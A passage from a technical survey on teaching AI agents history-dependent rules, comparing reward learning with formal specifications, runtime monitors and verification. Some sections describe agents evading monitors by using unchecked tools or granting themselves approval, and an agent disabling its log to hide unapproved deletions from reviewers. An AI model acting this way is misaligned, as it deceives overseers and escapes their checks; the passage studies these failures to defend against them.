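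The deletion rule needs more than "before", which requires only some earlier approval and would accept "a, d, d" (one approval followed by two deletions). A developer could add a condition on stored data, using a function that reports whether there is a live approval. That function would then have to keep track of approvals, and someone would have to check its code.

Rules that require a future action are harder to enforce because Agent-C can block a call to open a file, for example, but can't make the model close one. If the agent stops before making a required call, the run ends with an error status.

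The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and added 17 adversarial tasks each for its retail and airline settings. These are the retail results, where "completed" means that the agent finished the task without breaking a policy:

| Model and safeguard | Kept the policies | Completed | Harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
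| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether the agent follows a written policy, and AgentSpec checks hand-written rules. The perfect scores for keeping the policies are expected given the proof, so it is more informative that blocking didn't stop the agents from finishing their work. With Qwen3-32B, though, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), and Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

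A perfect score doesn't show that the rules match the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a set of rules from the policy text, and with Qwen3-8B these produced exactly the same retail scores as the hand-written rules, even though the two sets differed. Comparing automata is a good way to find differences that don't show up in the benchmark scores.

### Rules about places and text

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each policy clause into spatial, temporal and textual parts. In the paper's main example, an agent plans medical evacuations. It obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each of these calls is acceptable on its own, but the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, which a protected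 aircraft may not carry. To refuse the last call, a monitor has to combine the aircraft's position, its earlier change of status and the text.

Each part has its own monitor, which returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The "presumably" verdicts come from fallible methods such as matching keywords in text. The system applies each proposed call to a copy of its world model and takes the worst of the monitors' verdicts. It carries out the call only if that verdict is acceptable.

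In each of two military settings, the researchers tried nine attacks and nine legitimate tasks. With one monitor, 78% of the attacks succeeded, and with the best pair, 33% did. With all three monitors, 11% succeeded if the system blocked only definite violations, and none did if it also blocked presumed ones. The system refused no legitimate tasks. However, the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, and rephrased text could evade the keyword matcher.

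They argue that one temporal formula can't replace the spatial monitor. Suppose a patient's record must never be able to reach an unauthorised server. A first-order formula can express that the two are connected directly, or by a path of two or three connections. But no single formula covers paths of every length in networks of every size, and temporal operators don't help, because they relate moments in time, not places in the network. A designer could list all the paths in a fixed network, but the list becomes incomplete as soon as the agent opens a new channel.

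This result applies only to metric first-order temporal logic. Kekatos and colleagues note that logics with recursion can express reachability, and that a formula can read the current connections if the network has a known maximum size. Alternatively, as with the "every second deletion" rule, the labelling function could compute reachability at each step and emit the event "exposed", which leaves only the rule G ¬exposed.

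Their most useful finding for other systems may be how their own enforcement failed. Three tools could put a record somewhere without triggering the spatial check, so an agent could use one of them to get around a blocked action. The agent could also grant itself the authority a rule required. In the deletion example, these faults would correspond to a "move to trash" tool that doesn't emit d and an agent that presses its own "approve" button. The researchers fixed the second fault by recording who caused each event and ignoring authority the agent had granted itself.

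### Checking a learned reward model

A learned reward model gives every trajectory a score, so a program can't test it for contradictions as it would a formula. The usual check is held-out accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the behaviour people preferred, on comparisons it didn't see in training. This measures average performance on similar data, so if only 1% of the held-out comparisons involve a second deletion after one approval, a model that gets all of them wrong can still be 99% accurate.

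Hand-made probe trajectories can target such cases. For the deletion rule, good probes change the order of events but keep their number the same:

| Should score higher | Should score lower | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| a, d | d, a | Approval comes first |
| a, d, a, d | a, a, d, d | Each approval covers one deletion |
| a, then fifty o's, d | d, then fifty o's, a | Approvals don't expire |

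Another useful probe compares "a, a, d" with "o, a, d". If the first scores higher, the model is rewarding unnecessary approvals.

With only three possible events, a program could score all 797,160 sequences of up to 12 events and look for mistakes. But there are about 3.5 billion sequences of exactly 20 events, and a model that reads raw states has far more possible inputs, so probes can reveal errors but can't rule them out.

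Formal verification tries to prove a property for all inputs. The direct method for a recurrent network is to copy it once for each step and analyse the copies as one large network. An LSTM with 64 hidden units applies about 320 nonlinear functions per step, or 32,000 over 100 steps, and the difficulty of an exact proof can grow exponentially with the number of these functions. The proof covers only sequences of the chosen length.

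*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids copying the network for each time step by looking for an invariant, a property of the hidden state that every step preserves. Suppose a reward model stores approvals in a number h, with h ≥ 0.8 for a live approval and h ≤ 0.2 for none. Six one-step checks, one for each combination of region and event, can prove that the model penalises every unapproved deletion in sequences of any length. If each event o multiplies h by 0.99, a value of 0.8 falls to 0.792 and leaves its region. The check then fails, which reveals that the model gradually loses stored approvals.

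Large reward models are too large for these methods to verify. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Proofs that treat a network's rounded numbers as exact real numbers also may not apply to the network as it runs. A designer can instead extract an automaton from the reward model and verify the automaton, but then has to show that it agrees with the reward model.

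### Why a small reward error can cause a large loss

Even an accurate reward model can produce a bad agent. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test clips show an agent wiping a whole folder without approval. Each of those clips should score −1, but the reward model gives it 2. The model scores every other clip correctly, at 1 or below. Its average error is only 0.003, and it ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But an agent that maximises the learned score will wipe folders every time.

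A reward model can have a low average error on its data and still lead to high regret, meaning that the agent's true expected return falls far below the best possible one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) calls this an error-regret mismatch and proves that, for any fixed average error, however small, it can occur under some realistic data distributions. Training the agent changes which behaviour occurs, so the average error over the old data is no longer a good guide to the reward model's accuracy on the new behaviour.

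They also prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret for a given data distribution. A calculation shows why both results can be true. If the average error is ε and every possible run makes up at least a share m of the data, the error on any single run is at most ε/m. The agent's choice is therefore at most 2ε/m worse than the best one. In the folder example, m is at most 0.001, so guaranteeing regret below 0.1 this way would require an average error below 0.00005.

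This bound is much weaker for history-dependent goals because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. If the data covered all sequences of 20 events equally, each sequence would make up about one in 3.5 billion of the examples. A reward model with the right memory can do better by treating many histories alike, but a good average result on test data doesn't prove that it does.

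A common safeguard in training language models is to penalise the new policy for moving too far from the old one. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches can occur even with this kind of penalty.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in an AI system, because they assume that conditions in use will resemble those in testing. A million safe test miles say less about a self-driving car if other drivers later become more aggressive around it. They propose combining three components:

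- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment;
- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The check on the storage agent is a small example of this. The proposal extends the idea to much larger systems, including ones whose world models are partly machine-learned.

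Critics object that the proof is only about the model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program was free of certain faults, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most worrying threats in enough detail. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered just 20 minutes of its life. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

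*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, accepts the first point but argues that an imprecise model can still support a useful proof. If a model specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that is true, then any proof that relies on it holds. Similarly, the storage model allows the owner to approve something, or a command to time out, at any suitable moment instead of predicting when, and the proof for the repaired agent covers every case.

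Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for a model that may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives a lower bound of 99.9%, but an ε of one in a thousand gives a lower bound of only 37%. It is difficult to establish ε. Accuracy on past data isn't enough because, as with reward models, the agent may go where the model is wrong. Yu (2026) likewise concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to use.

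The reply to the critics seems strongest for goals like the deletion rule, where software records nearly everything that matters. It is much weaker for a goal like "cause no harm", because nobody can list all the relevant effects, even roughly. *Containment Verification* (2026), a method for proving properties of agent software, is narrow in scope, like the deletion rule. Its proofs cover an agent's actions but not whether the agent's statements are true. They also apply to a model of the software, not directly to the running Python code.

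The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on the proposal, but the programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that its plan to train specialised ones was no longer worthwhile. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann makes cybersecurity the first application area and expects AI agents to produce proofs on a large scale, so people would have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

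One of those assumptions is that the labelling function is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which neural networks connect logical terms to the world, so a network might read the owner's emails and decide which ones count as approvals. If it mistakes "let me think about it" for approval, the agent can delete the file while the automaton stays in an accepting state. The proof is still valid under its assumptions, but it doesn't protect against that deletion.

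Monitoring can catch some of these errors. The *Safeguarded AI* programme plans to compare incoming observations with the world model during use, and the reply to the critics suggests switching to a more cautious controller when the two don't match. For the storage agent, a simple start would be to count the missing files each night. If more files have disappeared than the log shows as deleted, something is deleting files without emitting d.

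## How much data and effort each approach needs

Teaching an agent a history-dependent goal takes people's time to judge behaviour and the agent's steps in its environment, and it may also require a written rule and a labelling function that connects the rule to the environment. Learning from comparisons relies mostly on human judgements, while a formal specification replaces most of them with the work of writing the rule and labelling function. Both approaches need environment steps, because an agent that has the right goal still has to learn how to achieve it.

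### How many comparisons a rule needs

Suppose the right rule is one of M candidates. If ties aren't allowed, each answer to "which run is better?" gives at most one bit of information. No learner can then be sure of identifying the rule with fewer than log₂ M answers. With the three events of the deletion example (approval, deletion, other), richer classes of rules contain many more candidates:

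| Class of rules | Number of candidates | Minimum answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each event is always allowed or always forbidden | 8 | 3 |
| Automata with 3 states | 157,464 | 18 |
| Automata with 10 states | about 10³³ | 110 |
| Any rule on sequences of ten events | 2⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹ | 59,049 |

A three-state automaton has nine transitions with three possible targets each, and each state either accepts or rejects, which gives 3⁹ × 2³ candidates. Some automata describe the same rule, so the figures for automata are somewhat too high. Allowing more memory requires fairly few additional answers as long as the memory is small. If any rule is possible, the learner needs one answer for each of the 59,049 sequences, because an answer about one sequence gives no information about the others.

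Real learners need more answers than this, since people are inconsistent and the learner can't always ask the ideal question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that their algorithm needs at most about

d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²

comparisons, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here ε is how far the final policy's expected score may fall short of the best, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. R_max is the largest possible difference between two scores, and d is the number of features in the model of people's preferences.

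A richer class of rewards raises both |R| and d. The number of candidates, |R|, matters only through its logarithm, but d can grow quickly. For example, with three possible events, a score with a separate feature for every combination of the last five events needs 3⁵ = 243 features.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers language models that give one response to each prompt. People score the response as a whole, so the score can depend on the order of events within it. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose environment reacts between its actions, and they leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

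Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, study comparisons of whole trajectories in a Markov decision process. Their bound on regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy, grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. Making the average shortfall ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The bound also grows with episode length and with two measures of how rich the learner's class of functions is. But they assume that a trajectory's score is a sum of Markov rewards, so their result applies to the deletion rule only if the state already includes the memory the rule needs.

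### Why large score differences are expensive

Until 2025, all known bounds for algorithms that collect comparisons during training grew exponentially with R_max, because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat when one option is much better than the other.

Suppose runs A and B are 10 and 9 points better than a bad run C. If people compare A with B directly, they choose A 73% of the time, so a few dozen answers are probably enough to show which is better. If they compare each run only with C, A loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and B about once in 8,100, so telling A and B apart takes tens of thousands of answers. If A were 20 points better than C, it would lose about once in 485 million comparisons.

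Feng and Fu's bound has the same problem because it depends on a constant κ, which measures how flat the curve can get. They give κ as 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but by their own definition κ must cover every score difference up to the length of the episode, which makes it about 22,000 for ten-step episodes.

Rules that everyone agrees on produce large score differences. If reviewers 99.99% of the time choose a run that follows the deletion rule over one that breaks it, the best-fitting penalty for breaking it is about 9.2. Comparisons with a rule-breaking run then give very little information about which of two acceptable runs is better.

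Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by changing what people compare. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, compares responses from the policy in training with responses from a fixed opponent, initially the original model. The improved policy becomes the new opponent after each batch of comparisons, about R_max times in all. Because the opponent improves along with the policy, the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. The algorithm also favours responses that might win more often, rather than those that might score highly, as earlier methods did.

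The new bound isn't always smaller in practice. If R_max is 10, R_max⁷ is ten million, while e¹⁰ is only about 22,000. Ignoring everything else in the bounds, the seventh power becomes smaller than the exponential only when R_max exceeds about 21.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3% on prompts like those in training, compared with 72.4% for a standard method that doesn't explore deliberately. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, SE-POPO scored 40.1 and the standard method scored 36.1. A reward model supplied the preferences during training, so these results don't show how many human answers the method would save.

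### A limit on learning LTL objectives

A written formula removes the need for comparisons, but the agent still has to learn how to satisfy it. Researchers often ask whether an algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. It must do this within a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

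Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of any sequence determine whether the sequence satisfies the formula. For example, "approve something in each of the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually approve something" and "never delete anything" are not.

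They explain the result with two environments that an agent can't easily tell apart. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | Moves to h with probability p | Moves to q with probability p |
| Environment 2 | Moves to q with probability p | Moves to h with probability p |

Otherwise the agent stays in g, and once it reaches h or q it can never leave. The goal is F h, "eventually reach h". An agent that always takes the right action succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, because it has unlimited time, while one that always takes the wrong action is certain to fail.

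Until the agent leaves g for the first time, its experience is the same in both environments. Any policy that succeeds with probability x in one succeeds with probability 1 − x in the other, so no policy is good in both. The chance of seeing an informative transition in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 1%, so the agent has to guess the other 99% of the time.

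More steps help if p is fixed. To choose correctly at least 90% of the time in both environments, an algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) steps with δ = 0.1, which is about 161,000 steps for this p. If p is a hundred times smaller, it needs at least 16 million. Because p is unknown, no fixed number of steps is enough for every environment, even if the agent can try any action in any state at any time.

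Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this problem, including one by Bozkurt and colleagues, and varied p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of steps the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

### The deletion rule with and without an end

The deletion rule isn't finitary over infinite runs. The sequence "o, o, o, …" never breaks the rule, but an unapproved deletion after any number of o's would, so no finite number of o's is enough to determine whether the whole run satisfies it.

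Suppose the storage agent has to use one of two cleaning tools at every step. Tool A never deletes anything, while tool B deletes a file without approval once in every 100,000 uses on average. If the agent runs forever, it is certain to break the rule if it always uses B, but not if it always uses A. After 1,000 trials of each tool, however, the agent has a 99% chance of having seen no difference between them.

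If episodes last 100 steps, the rule becomes finitary and therefore PAC-learnable. An agent that always uses tool B then breaks the rule in only 0.1% of episodes, which is acceptable if the designer tolerates a 1% chance of a violation per episode. A tool that exceeded this limit would fail at least once in about 10,000 uses, and 30,000 trials would reveal such a fault with 95% probability. When episode length is fixed, a fault too rare to find therefore adds little to the chance of a violation.

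The guarantee requires more trials as episodes get longer. For an episode of a million steps, the same tolerance and confidence would take about 300 million trials of each tool. Plain LTL is also a clumsy way to write such limits. Yang and colleagues point out that "a is true for 100 steps" becomes a formula with 100 parts, although other specification languages can express it briefly.

### Average reward has the same problem

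Rewards can pose the same difficulty as logical specifications. Suppose the storage agent earns 1 for each step on which the rule is intact and 0 for each step after it breaks, and the objective is its long-run average reward. The agent averages 1 with Tool A and 0 with Tool B, because with Tool B the rule will eventually break and stay broken. Telling the two tools apart takes as many trials as before.

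Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) give an example of this kind in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes more generally that no PAC algorithm exists for long-run average reward, because such rewards can encode rules like "never delete anything". Translating LTL into average reward therefore doesn't restore the PAC guarantee, although *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* uses this translation to learn optimal policies in the limit.

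LTL and average reward both use an infinite horizon without discounting, so a tiny change in a transition probability can change a policy's value from 1 to 0.

### Changing the objective

Discounting removes these jumps, because a discounted reward changes continuously with the risk of a violation. With γ = 0.99 and the same rewards, an agent that can't tell the tools apart loses only about 0.1 out of 100 by choosing tool B.

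Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a general condition in their 2023 paper on continuous objectives. An objective is PAC-learnable if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that share their first H steps have values within ε of each other. (The paper requires a fixed limit on the number of steps, but not a polynomial one.) Discounted reward machines meet the condition. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after about step 460 can change the total by at most 1 out of a possible 100. The condition also covers a version of LTL in which each temporal operator applies only for a random, limited time.

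These objectives are learnable because they give little weight to the distant future, but this changes the goal. A company that plans to run its storage agent for years may care a lot about a tool that deletes a file without approval once in 100,000 uses.

### Knowing something about the environment

A designer can keep the original LTL objective if they know a lower bound on the environment's nonzero transition probabilities, because this bound limits how rare an important event can be.

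Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the *recurrence time* T, which is roughly how long a run must be to show, with high probability, what the agent will keep doing forever. Given T, their algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy in at most polynomially many steps. It treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as a sure success, which leads it to try that action.

The guarantee takes a lot of data and computation even for a tiny problem. In one of their experiments, an agent on a small grid must keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap. Combined with the automaton, the problem has 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19. Their formula requires about 71 million samples of an action in a given state before the algorithm treats its effects as known. The program took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees only that, with 90% probability, the policy's chance of success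 is within 0.3 of the best possible. In practice, every policy they observed was optimal, and they suggest that far fewer samples may be enough.

The recurrence time is also hard to know in advance. Perez and colleagues bound it with a formula that uses the smallest transition probability, which is 0.2 on this grid. The resulting bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true recurrence time is 19 steps.

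In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) also assume a known lower bound on transition probabilities, but they measure performance during learning. For each episode, they take the gap between the best possible chance of satisfying the formula and the chance under the policy used. Regret is the sum of these gaps. It grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average gap approaches zero. Ignoring constants, regret after a million episodes would be about 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for an adaptation of an earlier method. A designer can use the bound to decide when to stop training.

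### Learning without a deadline

An algorithm can approach the best policy as training continues, even with no information about the transition probabilities. Recent work is mostly about *reachability*, maximising the probability of ever reaching certain target states. Any LTL objective can be turned into a reachability problem once the possible transitions are known.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that repeatedly lowers its guess for the smallest transition probability. It assumes that this probability is at least 1/2 in stage 1, 1/4 in stage 2, 1/8 in stage 3 and so on, and runs a PAC algorithm under each assumption. If the true value is 0.00001, the assumption first holds in stage 17. The tolerance and the failure probability also halve at each stage. With probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies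 after some stage, although the agent never detects that it has reached that stage. This guarantee is stronger than a vanishing average shortfall, which still allows occasional bad policies forever.

The newest result is Quasar, an algorithm Chang and Bansal presented in October 2026 in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*. It learns optimal reachability policies in the limit without estimating transition probabilities. Quasar is Q-learning without a discount factor, with values fixed at 1 for target states and 0 for dead ends. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, its table has 10,000 values, while a full table of transition probabilities would have 10 million. On a standard set of benchmarks, one version of Quasar needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

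The proof requires that the agent can't put off an ending forever. The storage agent can, by doing nothing, so someone would first have to replace each region where it can linger with a single state. That requires knowing which transitions are possible. Chang and Bansal consider a guarantee in the limit close to the best possible for such objectives.

### What a known reward machine saves

Much better bounds are available if the designer supplies a reward machine and the agent learns from episodes of fixed length. The simplest method combines the environment with the machine and runs a standard algorithm on the result. With O environment states, A actions, Q machine states, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, the regret of this method grows at least as fast as √(HQOAT).

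Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, remove Q from the main term. Their algorithm's regret grows as √(HOAT), apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. To do this, they assume, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do for counterfactual experiences, that the environment responds the same way whatever state the machine is in. To reach the same average regret, the simple method may need up to 3 times as many steps as theirs for the three-state deletion machine, and up to 100 times as many for a machine with 100 states.

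The proof guarantees that this bound's main term dominates only after very long training, about 66 million steps for a grid of 16 cells with 4 actions and 10-step episodes. Still, the algorithm did better than earlier ones in Lin and Zhang's experiments. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) prove upper and lower bounds for agents that maximise average reward instead, and also find that using the reward machine's structure reduces regret.

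Lin and Zhang's other main result is an algorithm that explores before anyone has chosen a reward and collects enough data to find a nearly optimal policy later for any history-dependent reward. A company could therefore gather the data once and reuse it each time managers revise the deletion rule. The bound on the number of episodes doesn't depend on how much memory the rule needs, but it grows with the fifth power of the number of environment states, so doubling the states multiplies it by 32. The result assumes that a planner can find a good policy for the chosen reward, which may be very difficult if the reward depends on the history in a complicated way.

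### Human time

Contractors for Christiano and colleagues typically took four seconds per comparison, a rate at which 1,000 comparisons take about 67 minutes. They were comparing short clips of visible movement, so a reviewer who has to look for an approval 50 events before a deletion will probably need longer.

The evidence on specifications is much weaker. Lin and Zhang consider it natural to assume that the learner knows the reward machine, because human experts specify the rewards in most applications. Yang and colleagues say that researchers adopted LTL partly to reduce the work of designing rewards. Neither paper measures the effort involved, so there is no figure in hours to compare with the timings for preference comparisons.

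Besides writing the rule, someone has to check the labelling function. Suppose a program decides which emails count as approvals. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen emails that the program accepted and finds no mistakes, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted emails are not approvals. Estimating how many real approvals the program misses takes another sample. So a formal specification can need hundreds of human judgements too. The same automaton works for a new storage system, but the labelling function and its checks may have to be redone.

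Language models can reduce the writing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for Kamath and colleagues, but someone still has to review the rules.

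## How each approach fails

Reward models and formal specifications can both fail when a person conveys the objective, when a program computes it from observations, when the objective omits something, and when an agent optimises it. The two approaches mostly fail in different ways at each of these points. Researchers have proposed many remedies but measured the effects of only some.

### Reviewers who see only part of a run

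People who compare runs rarely see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a reviewer who sees observations instead of the full trajectory, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training assumes that the reviewer saw everything, so the reward model learns to score runs by how good they look to the reviewer instead of by their actual return.

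Suppose an agent gains 2 points for freeing disk space, loses 1 for asking the owner and loses 10 for an unapproved deletion. An agent that asks and then deletes scores 1. Another agent switches off the log and deletes without asking, so its true score is −8. The reviewer sees only that space is now free. With probability p, the reviewer believes that the agent deleted something without approval, and otherwise believes that an automatic clean-up freed the space, which would score 2. The silent deletion therefore looks worth 2 − 10p on average. If p is below 10%, this is more than the 1 point for asking first, and training teaches the agent to switch off the log.

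Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes reviewers overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, so it looks better than that policy. They also define *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some real value so that reviewers underestimate it less. For example, it might ask for a second approval just before each deletion because reviewers often miss the first. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

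The same equations can describe forgetting, because the reviewer's belief can be any probability distribution. A reviewer who forgets the first half of a long log can be modeled as one who never saw it.

The correction is to include the reviewer's belief in the preference model. In four small test cases with simulated reviewers, the standard method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the choices didn't contain enough information to determine the right returns. The correction also requires knowing what reviewers believe, and the researchers assumed this knowledge in their experiments.

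Even then, the data sometimes can't determine the right scores. If p is 5%, scores of −8 for the silent deletion and 2 for the clean-up make the silent deletion look worth 0.05 × (−8) + 0.95 × 2 = 1.5. Scores of 11 and 1 give the same average. No number of comparisons can show which pair is right unless the reviewer also judges clean-ups that are clearly visible. Keeping a log that the agent can't switch off would help more.

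*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses the case where the learner can't see the full state. The learner uses an imperfect model of the environment to estimate the hidden state from noisy observations, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to these estimates. The paper's bound on the reward error has one term that shrinks as people make more comparisons and another that depends on the errors in the environment model, so more comparisons can't make up for a poor model.

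Their guarantee also requires the environment to "forget" its past quickly enough. Let κ₁ be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two hidden states under the same action, and let κ₂ be the corresponding overlap for observations. The condition is

(1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) < 1.

A lasting approval violates the theorem's condition. If nothing happens, the approval's status doesn't change, so the two hidden states, live and missing, have no overlap and κ₁ is 0. The left side of the condition is then at least 1, whatever κ₂ is. The estimates may still be accurate in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for this kind of memory.

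### People who write and read formulas

A designer who writes a formula avoids the problem of what reviewers can see, but has to write what they mean. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people with some experience of LTL to translate short English sentences into formulas and formulas into English. Most of the questions were about three coloured lights. These are the shares of wrong answers:

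| Group | Writing formulas | Reading formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing specifications was to leave out an "always" operator (G). Without it, the deletion rule becomes d → Y(¬d S a), which applies only to the first step. This rule stops the agent from starting with a deletion but allows every other sequence, including "o, d, d, d".

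In reading, "until" caused the most trouble. Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 in the later group, overlooked that "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen eventually. A reader with this misconception would accept ¬d U a where the deletion rule needs ¬d W a. (Even the paper seems to slip here. It calls the formula G(Red) U ¬Red unsatisfiable, but under the standard definition, any sequence that starts with the red light off satisfies it.)

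Working out everything that a specification allows seems to be harder still. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

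The participants were also biased towards approving specifications. They did well on valid ones, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and then stopped. A manager who checked the rule "each deletion needs some earlier approval" this way would think of "a, d", find it acceptable and never consider "a, d, d". The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

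Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees did not significantly change accuracy, although people preferred the English. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, but the problem remained. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside a specification, but did not test this. Programs that compare two automata can supply good examples because they find runs on which the automata disagree.

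*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two simpler ways of writing an objective. People who were mostly new to AI watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car. They then specified the behaviour twice, once by listing facts that should be true at the end (a goal) and once by scoring actions in particular situations (a reward). In the main study, 15 people did this for three tasks. Only 18% of their goals were correct, compared with 47% of their rewards.

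People described goals in a language that covers only the final state, and their most frequent mistake was to include a condition that was true only earlier in the task. If the robot picked up a suitcase and later put it down, they might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal, which made the goal impossible to achieve. A temporal formula can require the robot to hold the suitcase first and put it down later, but the study didn't test formulas.

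The researchers then added animations showing when each fact stopped being true. Five new participants wrote 73% of goals and 67% of rewards correctly. In another version, where people scored facts without reference to actions, both figures were 67%. A separate group of 15 picked the video that matched a given specification, and was right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. People strongly preferred goals and wrote them in a little over half the time rewards took, so ease of use isn't a reliable guide to accuracy.

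None of these studies tested whether the same people do better by comparing runs or by writing formulas, but mistakes in the two methods have different effects. A reviewer's random slips partly cancel out over many comparisons, while a missing "always" in a formula affects every run until someone notices it. The author can then fix it in seconds. If reviewers consistently overlook early approvals, the error is harder to correct, because the learner needs new comparisons or a better model of what they overlook.

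### Features that merely accompany success

A reward model can learn the wrong criterion even if every comparison is labeled correctly. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for reward models that rely on spurious correlations in their training data. Suppose the owner answers requests only during office hours. Approved deletions then happen by day and most unapproved ones at night, so a reward model can fit the comparisons well by relying on the time of day instead of the owner's approval.

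Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how serious this can be. They used three simulated robot tasks and 52,326 comparisons for each, which a program labelled using the true reward. The reward models did very well on new comparisons, but the agents that trained on them did badly:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
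|---|---|---|---|
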